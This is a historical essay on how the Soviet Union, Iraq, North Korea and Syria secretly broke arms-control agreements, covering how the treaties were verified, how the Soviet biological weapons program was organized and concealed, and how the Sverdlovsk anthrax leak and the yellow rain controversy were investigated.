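# Covert treaty violations by closed states, from Biopreparat to Syria's chemical weapons

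## What the states promised and how compliance was to be checked

Arms control agreements are promises between governments to limit certain weapons or give them up. Between the 1970s and the 2020s, the Soviet Union, Iraq, North Korea and Syria each made such promises, broke them and tried to hide it. Most of the cases concern biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and one concerns a Soviet radar. Proposals to limit advanced AI by international agreement have brought new interest in this history, because a government could sign such an agreement and then build prohibited systems in secret.

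On 5 August 1971, the Soviet Union and the United States submitted identical drafts of a treaty banning biological weapons to the disarmament conference in Geneva. At the end of that year, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons program. The Soviet government still signed the treaty on 10 April 1972. The program continued after the treaty took effect in March 1975, in violation of international law.

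The lack of inspection provisions only partly explains the covert violations. Britain, which had proposed the Biological Weapons Convention, wanted it to ban research and provide for on-site verification. Leitenberg notes that the version Washington and Moscow negotiated did neither, so Soviet leaders could sign without expecting inspections. But Iraq hid a nuclear program while international inspectors were making regular visits, and Syria kept back chemical weapons under a treaty with unusually intrusive inspection rules.

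All four were closed states, meaning they had no free press, independent courts or legislature able to investigate, and their citizens could not safely reveal official secrets. In an open state, a reporter or a parliamentary committee may uncover a forbidden program before any foreigner does. Outsiders watching a closed state depend far more on verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement.

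Verification often starts from a declaration, a state's formal list of the sites, materials or weapons that an agreement covers. Inspectors compare the list with what they find, but a government bent on cheating will leave the forbidden site off it. Safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) accounting and inspection of nuclear material in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, share this weakness to the extent that they rely on declarations. A challenge inspection offers a way around it by taking inspectors to a suspected, undeclared site at another party's request. States can also monitor each other remotely, chiefly through satellites and signals interception. Diplomats call these methods "national technical means", and they require neither a declaration nor access to the other side's territory.

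### The six agreements

| Agreement | Date | What it banned | How others could check | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Signed 1972, in force 1975 | Developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons | No inspections; consultation, then a complaint to the UN Security Council | Treaty |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Signed and in force 1972 | Nationwide missile defense, and new early-warning radars except on the edge of national territory, facing outward | National technical means, plus a joint commission for disputes | Treaty |
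| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Signed 1968, in force 1970 | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons, for states that had none | IAEA safeguards, at first almost entirely on declared nuclear material | Treaty |
| Security Council Resolution 687 | April 1991 | Iraqi chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and missiles with a range over 150 km | A declaration, then inspection of any site the inspectors chose | Binding Council decision |
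| Agreed Framework | October 1994 | Running or building five named North Korean plutonium facilities | IAEA monitoring of the freeze | Political commitment |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed 1993, in force 1997 | Developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons | Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections | Treaty |

### Who could look, and where

The Biological Weapons Convention gave outsiders the fewest means of checking compliance. Instead of listing forbidden germs, it bans any agent or toxin whose type or quantity cannot be explained by medicine, protection or some other peaceful use. In *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, Tuzmukhamedov (2021) sums up this test as type, quantity and purpose. Much of the equipment is dual use, meaning that it has both permitted and prohibited uses. A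 fermenter, for example, can serve a vaccine plant or a weapons plant, and a satellite photograph can't show its purpose. A party with doubts could consult the suspected state under Article V, and if that failed it could take its evidence to the Security Council under Article VI. The Council could then open an investigation, but it didn't have to, and the Soviet Union held a veto there.

The 1972 ABM Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had no inspectors either, but it dealt with objects that satellites can see. Its premise was that limiting missile defenses would help curb the race in offensive missiles. The treaty set special rules for large radars because they take years to build and could serve as the base of a nationwide defense. Under Article VI, each side could place new early-warning radars only along its periphery, "oriented outward", where they could warn of an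 attack but were poorly placed to guide a defense of the interior.

Article XII required each side to rely on national technical means and forbade both interference with the other side's and deliberate concealment that would impede them. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the treaty with setting the precedent for accepting such monitoring openly. Disputes went to a Standing Consultative Commission, where each government supplied information "on a voluntary basis". The treaty also left a loophole, because its limits on large phased-array radars made an exception for tracking objects in space, as the US Department of State notes in its account of the treaty. A government caught with a radar in a prohibited place could therefore claim that it was for space tracking, and the dispute would then be about the radar's purpose.

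The NPT had a standing inspectorate from the start, but its work was narrow in practice. A state without nuclear weapons concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and reports its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none of it goes missing. FDD's *OPCW Scientific Briefing* (2019) includes a presentation on the IAEA that lists three current aims: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activity anywhere in the state. Before 1991 the IAEA put nearly all its effort into the first, and it gave more weight to undeclared activity only after the discovery of what Iraq had hidden.

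A state could join the Non-Proliferation Treaty years before inspections began. North Korea became a party on 12 December 1985, but according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), its safeguards agreement entered into force only on 10 April 1992. The agreement allowed special inspections, in which the agency could ask to see more than routine visits covered. A government could refuse, but it would then face a finding against it.

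Iraq, defeated in the 1991 Gulf War, had much less room to refuse. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) gave it fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its prohibited weapons and materials. A new Special Commission would then inspect biological, chemical and missile sites, both those Iraq declared and any others the commission designated, and the IAEA would do the same for nuclear sites. The Council kept its ban on Iraqi exports in place until it agreed that Iraq had done everything required. On paper this was the strongest inspection mandate of the six, but a victorious coalition had imposed it, which limits its use as a model for an agreement that governments join freely.

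The Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea, by contrast, covered only a handful of facilities. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite-moderated reactors, which are well suited to producing plutonium for bombs, and related plants. In return it would get two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003 and, until the first was finished, up to 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year. The IAEA lists the facilities under the freeze: a small working reactor, a fuel rod plant and a reprocessing laboratory at Yongbyon, and two unfinished reactors, one there and one at Taechon. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

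The *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994) does not mention uranium enrichment, the other main route to a bomb, and covers it only indirectly. North Korea promised to "consistently take steps" to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea, and in that declaration, as Pollack points out in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* (2003), both Koreas had undertaken not to possess enrichment plants. The framework also postponed the wider search. North Korea had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement, including whatever the IAEA needed to check its original declaration, only once a significant portion of the reactor project was complete, so for years inspectors could watch five known facilities closely but had little access to the rest of the country.

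The Chemical Weapons Convention combines most of these tools. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty from The Hague, assesses each member's declarations, inspects declared sites, and can investigate alleged use. Under *Article IX* of the convention, any member can also request a challenge inspection at any location in another member's territory, and the target may get as little as twelve hours' notice before inspectors reach its border. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous, abusive or beyond the treaty's scope, but only by a three-quarters majority of all its members within twelve hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The default is the opposite under the Biological Weapons Convention, where nothing happens unless the Security Council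 agrees to act.

The power to request a challenge inspection is formidable, but no government used it in the first twenty-four years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, instead of launching airstrikes.

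### Treaties, orders and political promises

Strictly speaking, some of the conduct in these cases broke no treaty, and the dates matter.

Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must refrain from defeating its purpose, a vaguer and weaker duty than obeying its terms. Iraq therefore did not breach a convention in force for it when it made biological weapons in the 1980s. Hiding them from April 1991 onward did breach Resolution 687, which the UN Security Council adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to issue binding orders. Iraq's nuclear case is simpler because it had been a party to the NPT since 1969.

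Syria stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013. In August of that year a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people, according to Kimball's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (2026). Under a plan that the United States and Russia brokered and the Security Council imposed, Syria had to join the treaty, declare its whole stockpile and let others destroy it. It deposited its accession on 14 September, and the convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October, as the OPCW announced (2013). Until that autumn, owning the stockpile violated no chemical weapons treaty that bound Syria, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which Syria had joined in 1968, banned only the use of such weapons in war. Syria breached the convention by leaving parts of its program out of its declaration, and by keeping and using chemical weapons afterward.

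The Agreed Framework was not a treaty. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, concluded in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996) that it was "a nonbinding political agreement". The State Department had argued the same, because the text said the two governments "decided" to take certain steps, where a binding text would have said "agreed". The department had wanted a nonbinding text so that the United States would not be legally obliged to provide North Korea with reactors. GAO found the wording less clear than the department did, since some clauses read like firm obligations, and gave more weight to how both sides behaved afterward. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* calls the framework an "executive agreement", a term that in American usage normally means a binding one.

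North Korea still had binding duties under its safeguards agreement. In November 1994 the Security Council described the freeze as a voluntary measure that went beyond what the NPT required, but stressed in the same statement that the safeguards agreement "remains binding and in force". When reports of secret enrichment emerged in 2002, the IAEA's board said that such a program would violate the agreement. North Korea denied that the agreement still required it to admit inspectors.

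These looser promises can reasonably be considered alongside the treaties. In each case, a government gave or accepted an undertaking, other governments relied on it (the United States, for example, shipped oil to North Korea), and the government then had something to hide from people who were looking for it. A legally binding promise does not make a centrifuge hall easier to find. Legal form mostly affects which body hears a later complaint and what that body may order. It may also affect motive. Iraq did not choose its obligations under Resolution 687 in any ordinary sense, and a government may feel freer to cheat on terms imposed on it than on terms it negotiated.

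### Suspicion, proof and action

Whether anyone suspected a breach, proved it or acted on it are separate questions, though histories of these cases often conflate them. The answers differed widely in North Korea's first dispute with the IAEA. In 1992 the agency's analysis of nuclear waste and plutonium did not match the country's declaration, which suggested that there was more plutonium than North Korea had admitted. The nuclear analyst David Albright has said that traditional safeguards might have missed the discrepancy, which the agency found with newer techniques such as sampling surfaces inside the plant. The agency asked to see two sites it thought might hold waste, and North Korea refused. On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's board found the country in non-compliance and referred the matter to the Security Council.

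That finding established that North Korea was blocking inspections it had agreed to, but not how much plutonium the country had. A decade later, the IAEA said it had never been able to verify the original declaration. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply in May 1993, but the dispute continued until the 1994 agreement.

The director of a major Soviet biological weapons laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989, giving American and British officials detailed inside evidence of the program. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which they pressed Soviet leaders to close it, without success. In 2003 the United States and its allies acted on a false positive when they went to war over Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist.

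The standard of proof varies as well. In 2020 OPCW investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out chemical attacks in March 2017, a lower standard than a criminal court would require. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* says this was the first time the organization's secretariat had formally charged a member with breaking the ban on use. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026), after the government responsible had fallen.

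The detection lag is the time from the start of a violation to its discovery, where discovery can mean either the first serious outside suspicion or proof. Western governments had serious suspicions about the Soviet biological program by 1980, five years after the treaty took effect, but a defector did not confirm them until nearly a decade later.

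## How the Soviet Union built and hid its biological weapons program

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons for decades before the program expanded in the early 1970s, starting in 1928. Nearly everything outsiders know about the decision to expand is second-hand, because Russia keeps the relevant military archives closed and the officers who ran the program have spoken about it only to deny it. The fullest history is a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed about a dozen former weapons scientists and dozens of other people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Their best informants came from the program's civilian wing. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, acknowledges that even managers there lacked the clearance to follow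 high-level decisions and learned much of what they knew from military colleagues in relaxed moments.

### Who pressed for the expansion

By the late 1960s the program lacked direction. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later held a senior post in it, claimed that the military command had considered shutting it down. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones pointless, and Soviet biologists were poorly placed to persuade them otherwise. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, had won the backing of Stalin and then Khrushchev, and the state suppressed genetics until 1964. Meanwhile, Western researchers were learning to move genes from one organism to another.

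Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and politically ambitious chemist at the Academy of Sciences, wanted the Soviet Union to catch up. In the early 1970s he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the country's ruling committee. In 1970 or 1971 he sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum arguing that national defense required the new genetics. Slides that Leitenberg prepared at the University of Maryland name three other scientists behind the memorandum. Vladimir Pasechnik, the institute director who defected in 1989, had never read it but said, based on what friends at the Academy had told him, that it called for a long-term commitment on the scale of the Soviet nuclear program.

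Ovchinnikov probably cared more about laboratories than about weapons. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new drugs and everything for one weapon. Zilinskas acknowledges that the remark may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists described Ovchinnikov's motives similarly.

He needed a military ally and found Yefim Smirnov, a general and physician who had run the General Staff's biological warfare directorate since the 1950s. Smirnov could use the new genetics to argue against colleagues who wanted to close the directorate. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most decisions about weapons to the military, and according to Alibek and Handelman's *Biohazard* (1999), he was nearly in awe of the country's leading scientists. The book is the memoir of Kanatjan Alibekov, an army doctor who became first deputy chief of Biopreparat, the program's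 civilian wing, and took the name Ken Alibek after defecting to the United States in 1992.

The sources disagree about when the expansion was approved. Leitenberg puts the approval at the end of 1971, and Zilinskas describes a top-secret edict from that year ordering the creation of Biopreparat. In the memoir, Ovchinnikov does not approach the Defense Ministry until 1972, and Brezhnev signs the decree in 1973. A later director of Ovchinnikov's institute also dated the first decree to 1973. The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is that the leadership approved the expansion in 1971 and issued the detailed orders in 1973, after signing the Biological Weapons Convention.

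### What the leaders believed about the United States

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks in front of reporters. Soviet officials were unimpressed, and their health minister complained of the "superficiality" of the tour when visiting a former American weapons laboratory in August 1972.

Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating. A secret Soviet decree of August 1967 had called for preparations to match the American chemical and biological program, which was then large. After 1969, according to Zilinskas, the usual Soviet theory was that Washington had closed its military laboratories for show and moved the work into universities and private companies. The Soviet Union soon hid its own weapons work in a very similar way. In later years the KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists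 that the United States still had a secret weapons program, but those scientists recalled no evidence for this.

Other evidence points toward opportunism. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence had enough information to know that the American program was over, but didn't pass it down. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" as they continued massive military programs. If the Americans had stopped, a secret program offered an advantage that no rival could match. Officials in different offices could also have had different motives, with a few knowing the truth and many more acting because they thought the American program was still a threat.

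The American government contributed to the confusion. From 1965, Leitenberg writes, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon announced the end of the offensive biological weapons program, they used a double agent to send a far more dangerous message, that the United States was secretly continuing it. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year.

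In their book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception operation "a horrendous mistake" and thought it might have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. The Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported their argument that a false belief about American work on anthrax may also have driven the huge expansion of the Soviet anthrax program. But two years later, Leitenberg told Congress he thought the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. None of his informants had heard of it, and it does not appear in the available Politburo papers or in any account of the scientists' memorandum. Soviet intelligence also never found a site in the United States where the supposed program could have been running.

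The lack of documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because the available Politburo papers begin in 1986 and military intelligence files remain closed. Motives are a better guide. Ovchinnikov wanted money for molecular biology and Smirnov wanted to save his directorate, and both would have wanted these things without any message from a double agent. At most, the deception probably gave them one more argument to use on doubters.

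### The organization

Leitenberg divides the program into four main parts, under the ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health and the new Biopreparat. The Defense Ministry's Fifteenth Directorate ran the old military institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk and tested weapons on an island in the Aral Sea. The Agriculture Ministry worked on diseases of livestock and crops. Several institutes of the Academy of Sciences contributed research. The Military-Industrial Commission supervised all of them, as it did every Soviet weapons project.

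Biopreparat, founded in 1973–74, was officially a civilian enterprise that developed medicines and vaccines, but it took its orders from the Fifteenth Directorate, and its first head was a general. Its main institutes studied bacteria at Obolensk, near Moscow, and viruses at Koltsovo, in Siberia, at a site later known as Vector. Pasechnik's institute in Leningrad worked on making the agents more effective as weapons, and a large plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could produce them. The Soviet Union already had a big civilian industry that used microbes to make drugs and animal feed, so a new fermentation plant had an obvious peaceful explanation.

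The government also built seven or eight reserve plants, which could begin mass production within a year of an order to prepare for war. This made the violation harder to see, because a reserve plant in peacetime might contain no weapons. While the Soviet Union still existed, CIA analysts judged that Moscow could keep its research and testing within limits that might pass as defensive and still make enough agent for weapons within months of starting production.

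Published estimates of the program's staff range from 25,000 to more than 60,000, mostly because they count different groups of people. *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993), an article based on Pasechnik's first interview, gives the lowest estimate.

| Number of people | Whom it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 60,000 | Everyone in research, testing, production and equipment design, across all ministries, in the late 1980s | Alibek and Handelman |
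| About 30,000 | Biopreparat employees, as part of the 60,000 | Alibek and Handelman |
| 25,000 | Biopreparat employees in the 1980s | Urban |
| 4,200 | All staff of Vector, a single Biopreparat institute | University of Maryland |
| 30 | Vector staff with clearance to know that the work was offensive | University of Maryland |

The remaining difference, between 25,000 and 30,000, is about what one would expect from two insiders recalling the size of a secret organization. Alibekov is the only source for the total of 60,000. Counts of facilities differ for similar reasons. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 for the whole program, while Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists five military facilities and nearly 50 others under civilian cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* counts about 50 centers, including those where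 weapons were only part of the work.

### How the program stayed hidden

To help conceal its secret institutes, the Soviet Union referred to them by post office box numbers. When Alibekov received his first posting in 1975, the letter gave only a box number. The posting was to Omutninsk, a forest complex that officially made pesticides. The guards at the gate wore no uniforms, children went to school inside the compound, and his commanding officer scolded him for arriving in military dress. He later carried two internal passports, one describing him as a civilian.

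Staff at the institutes heard different cover stories depending on their clearance. The University of Maryland slides describe an "open legend" for the local population and ordinary employees, in which the institute did civilian research. Staff with some clearance were told a "closed legend", in which the institute was developing defenses against biological attack. Only people with the highest clearance, known as F, officially knew that the purpose was offensive, and at Vector fewer than one employee in a hundred had that clearance.

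Both cover stories were partly true. About 15 percent of the work at Biopreparat's institutes was civilian, though according to the slides it was done to provide cover. The program also did a lot of genuine defensive research, often in the same buildings as the weapons work. Visitors could have seen real vaccine projects on which employees could have spent their whole careers.

Domaradskij doubted that many employees were fooled, saying that only someone very inexperienced could have failed to understand what the work was for. Accounts differ on what staff knew about the treaty. Pasechnik told Urban that he learned the work broke an international agreement only after he defected, although he had run an institute for years. Alibekov recalled a five-minute interview in 1975 in which a KGB officer told him about the treaty, said the Americans were violating it and wished him luck. Alibekov was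 a commissioned officer, and scientists at the Defense Ministry's own institutes were told much the same thing. Civilians at Biopreparat generally said that nobody had told them about the treaty. The party newspaper *Pravda* reported in 1975 that the convention had come into force, but it left out the articles that set out the main prohibitions.

Each institute had two KGB departments responsible for security and for all documents and communications, which would have included anything a scientist wanted to publish. At the end of Biopreparat's annual reviews, guards collected everyone's notes, and the scientists needed special permission to see them again. New recruits needed an official letter to buy a train ticket to their posts and couldn't tell anyone where they were going. Some senior people could still travel abroad, and Pasechnik defected on a business trip.

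By the late 1980s the program was also preparing for foreign inspectors. *Biohazard* is the only source for most of the details. Alibekov took charge of the preparations in 1988 and had the equivalent of $400,000 to spend on making the program's civilian cover more convincing. His staff drew up blueprints for a biodefense plant that didn't exist and hired dozens of civilians to pose as its engineers. They wrote a manual of likely questions, with answers for employees to memorize. When the head of the institute responsible warned that only the most gullible visitor would believe the story about pesticides, Alibekov rejected his report.

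The Central Committee's files contain some independent evidence of such planning. Vitaly Katayev, a former rocket designer who worked on the committee's staff from 1974 to 1991, kept more than 10,000 pages of internal documents on the arms race, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011). Even in these papers, officials referred to biological weapons as "special problems". By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing a timetable for destroying the weapons stockpile and the machines that filled the munitions. According to the University of Maryland slides, this was because negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty had raised the prospect of foreign inspectors visiting Soviet sites. The Politburo meant to keep the rest of the program, and advanced research continued. So expecting inspections, even under a different treaty, had some effect, but mainly on the most incriminating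 evidence.

### The foreign ministry and the false reply of 1990

Officially, the diplomats who had to defend the program knew little about it. According to Alibekov, an interagency commission met at the foreign ministry to answer American complaints, and its "experts in biological defense" were the people running the weapons program. When a foreign ministry official raised an American claim about Omutninsk at one meeting, Alibekov replied that the plant made biopesticides. The official grinned and told the experts they could at least tell him the truth.

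Katayev's papers describe a failed attempt by the Foreign Ministry to disclose slightly more. On 5 January 1990 it circulated a draft resolution proposing to tell the West that the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk was under investigation, and to exchange some information with the Americans. Five days later, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons. Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov gave way the next day and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, added that Karpov had had no right to disclose information about biological weapons.

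On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest based on what Pasechnik had revealed. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, wrote to President Mikhail Gorbachev and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. His letter gave them a selective and misleading account of the program. According to the University of Maryland slides, he also claimed that the Americans were doing the same work.

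Biopreparat wrote most of the official reply, which declared that the Soviet Union fully complied with the convention. According to Alibek and Handelman, Shevardnadze wouldn't sign the draft, so Alibekov took it to Karpov. Karpov read it and told Alibekov that he saw a troubled future ahead of him. He said he knew who Alibekov was and what he did, and added, "I know that none of what's written here is true," but he signed the draft.

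Only the memoir records this conversation, and it wrongly dates the Western protest to late 1989 and the draft reply to February 1990, months before the date in the Soviet documents. The exchange is believable, since Karpov had lost an argument over the same subject that January. The memoir is less reliable when it places Shevardnadze outside the small circle that knew about the program. He may have been at first, but Zaikov's letter also went to him, and Hoffman lists him among the leaders who discussed the concealment. On 1 August 1990, his talking points for a meeting with the US secretary of state included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

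### What the secrecy cost and what the weapons were for

The program was well funded. Alibekov, again from memory, put total spending in 1990 at close to a billion dollars, but the results were less impressive. Pasechnik accepted his post in 1975, but bureaucratic fights over staff and buildings delayed serious work at his institute until 1980, and he thought secrecy had made Biopreparat inefficient. One ambitious genetic project ran for about fifteen years before producing a result. The genetically modified agents, the purpose of the expansion, were tested and ready only by 1990, according to the University of Maryland slides, and everything in the stockpile was still of the older kind. Some of the delay must have come from the science, which was new and hard everywhere. But dividing the work into secret compartments kept scientists from learning from one another, and nobody outside the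 program could ask whether it was worth the money.

Secrecy also ruled out deterrence, because a government can't frighten an enemy with a weapon it denies having. The weapons could still be used by surprise, and Zilinskas thinks the General Staff may have valued that most, as a way to strike the survivors of a nuclear war with diseases they had no defenses against. He bases this on the educated guesses of former weapons scientists, who had never seen a war plan. Many of them named China as the target. Pasechnik doubted that the weapons would be of much use in battle, because diseases take days to develop. But undeclared weapons would have suited the covert, deniable attacks that he said Biopreparat's council had discussed.

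The evidence on delivery systems is inconclusive. Leitenberg found that the Soviet military had built sprayers and cluster bombs for aircraft that could not reach the continental United States, so the realistic targets were Europe and China. Alibekov described a 1988 meeting about loading biological agents onto SS-18 intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that such a warhead ever existed. He notes in his slides that the story does not appear in the records of Alibekov's debriefing by American officials.

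Perhaps the most telling evidence comes from interviews that American researchers conducted with senior Soviet military planners between 1990 and 1993. The planners talked at length about how they had expected to use nuclear weapons, and more briefly about chemical ones. Zilinskas reports that the word "biological" never appears in the two volumes based on the interviews. Either the planners were still keeping the secret, or very few of them had ever known that the Soviet Union had biological weapons.

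## How the Soviet biological program was exposed

An accident gave outsiders their first solid reason to suspect the program. In April and May 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals where the army had one of its biological institutes at a site called Compound 19. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals, and people usually catch it through the skin. Inhaled anthrax is much rarer and deadlier. The outside world heard nothing until early 1980, when a Russian émigré magazine in Frankfurt reported the epidemic and major Western newspapers followed.

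American intelligence analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and learned that the Soviet defense minister had visited the city. The archive calls these signs "possibly corroborative", which seems right, because something had gone wrong near a military site, but the images couldn't show what the site was for, and officials fighting an animal disease might also have put up roadblocks. The analysts had held this material for most of a year without seeing its importance because nobody had told them where to look.

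### The tainted meat story

The Soviet government blamed the epidemic on infected livestock. Articles in Soviet journals in 1980 said that anthrax had broken out among animals south of the city, and that people had caught it by eating infected meat or touching sick animals. American diplomats under Presidents Carter and Reagan raised the epidemic with Moscow six or seven times. The foreign ministry accused them of harming the Biological Weapons Convention or destroying détente.

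Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, repeatedly asked to bring independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. After he renewed the request in 1986, Soviet officials invited him to Moscow instead, to meet physicians who had dealt with the epidemic. Two of them visited the United States in 1988 and described 96 cases in detail. They said that 79 were intestinal infections from eating meat, 64 of them fatal, and that the other 17 were skin infections, none of them fatal. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) recall in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that those of them who attended the American meetings found this account plausible but wanted more evidence from autopsies and from tracing the victims.

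Parts of the story were true, so accepting it was less naive than it can look in hindsight. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle died of it that April. During the epidemic, posters in the city warned people against uninspected meat, and officials at highway checkpoints burned meat arriving from the south. The timing also seemed to fit. New cases had appeared for nearly six weeks, but inhaled anthrax was usually thought to make people ill within two to six days, so a single leak in early April seemed a poor explanation for someone who fell sick in mid-May.

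### The field investigation

Meselson's team finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to identify the victims from other sources. The best was a list of 68 dead that Russian officials had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and also asked about nine survivors. The team matched 61 names on the list to grave markers in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims.

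Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, still had notes and preserved specimens from 42 autopsies. These showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria, which was strong evidence against the meat story. After the specimens were re-examined, the team removed three people from the list because they had probably died of other causes, and added one unidentified man from the autopsy notes. This left 66 deaths and 11 survivors, for a total of 77 cases.

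The team then tried to work out where these people had been. It knew the home and workplace of 66 patients (by coincidence, the same number as the deaths). Most lived and worked in the south of the city, but nine neither lived nor worked there. The team learned from interviews that five of those nine had attended military reserve classes in the first week of April at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. One household still had a diary showing that the classes began on Monday, 2 April, and that the men went home each evening. If the reservists inhaled the bacteria at the base, they did so during the day that week.

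The team then marked on a map where each of the 66 patients had probably been during the day that week. Fifty-seven marks fell in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three other patients lived inside it. Three of the remaining six had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them there. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther south along the same line, the most distant 50 kilometers away.

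The team dated the release using weather records from the city's airport. Between the reservists' first class and the first recorded illness, on 4 April, the wind blew along this line only on Monday, 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of readings showed such a wind. The team concluded that the bacteria had escaped from Compound 19 that Monday. To explain the late cases, it cited experiments in which anthrax had survived in the lungs of monkeys for weeks before making them ill.

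One objection was that a leak from the compound should have affected people nearby the most. The team answered that a cloud widens as it travels and so reaches more people, and that nobody knew exactly where the residents of the two compounds had been that day. The Moscow Times' *anthrax probe points to military lab* reported that Meselson called the result "definitive proof". The evidence supports him on the location of the source.

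A leak does not in itself violate the treaty. Officials at Compound 19 told the Russian press that they had been developing an improved anthrax vaccine, which the convention allows, and that they knew of no leak. Meselson and colleagues wrote that they still did not know what work the compound had been doing or what had caused the release. Kanatjan Alibekov, the former deputy chief of Biopreparat, later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system and that staff soon noticed the mistake. He had not worked there, so his account is hearsay, though he was well placed to hear it. If he was right, the army knew the cause while the city's doctors were treating an illness they had not identified. They confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, a week after the first recorded case.

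### Yellow rain

While the argument over Sverdlovsk was still unresolved, the US government made a second accusation on much weaker evidence. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical proof of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. The United States alleged that the Soviet Union had supplied its allies in Laos and Vietnam with fungal toxins, and that aircraft had sprayed them on villages. Hmong refugees from Laos brought out leaves covered in yellow spots and described a "yellow rain" that made people sick. An American university laboratory reported finding fungal toxins in a few samples.

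The spots were mostly pollen. Meselson, the bee biologist Thomas Seeley and others noticed that the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them, and argued that the yellow rain was bee droppings. Wild honeybees in the region fly out together to defecate, and in 1984 a shower of their droppings fell on the scientists in Thailand. Government laboratories in the United States and Britain tested many more samples without confirming the toxins. American officials interviewed refugees again, more carefully, and found many of the earlier accounts unreliable.

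The American government never withdrew the charge, and some analysts still defend it, partly because refugees described real illnesses. But later research on the Soviet program, much of it based on interviews with its former scientists, has found no evidence that it produced such toxins.

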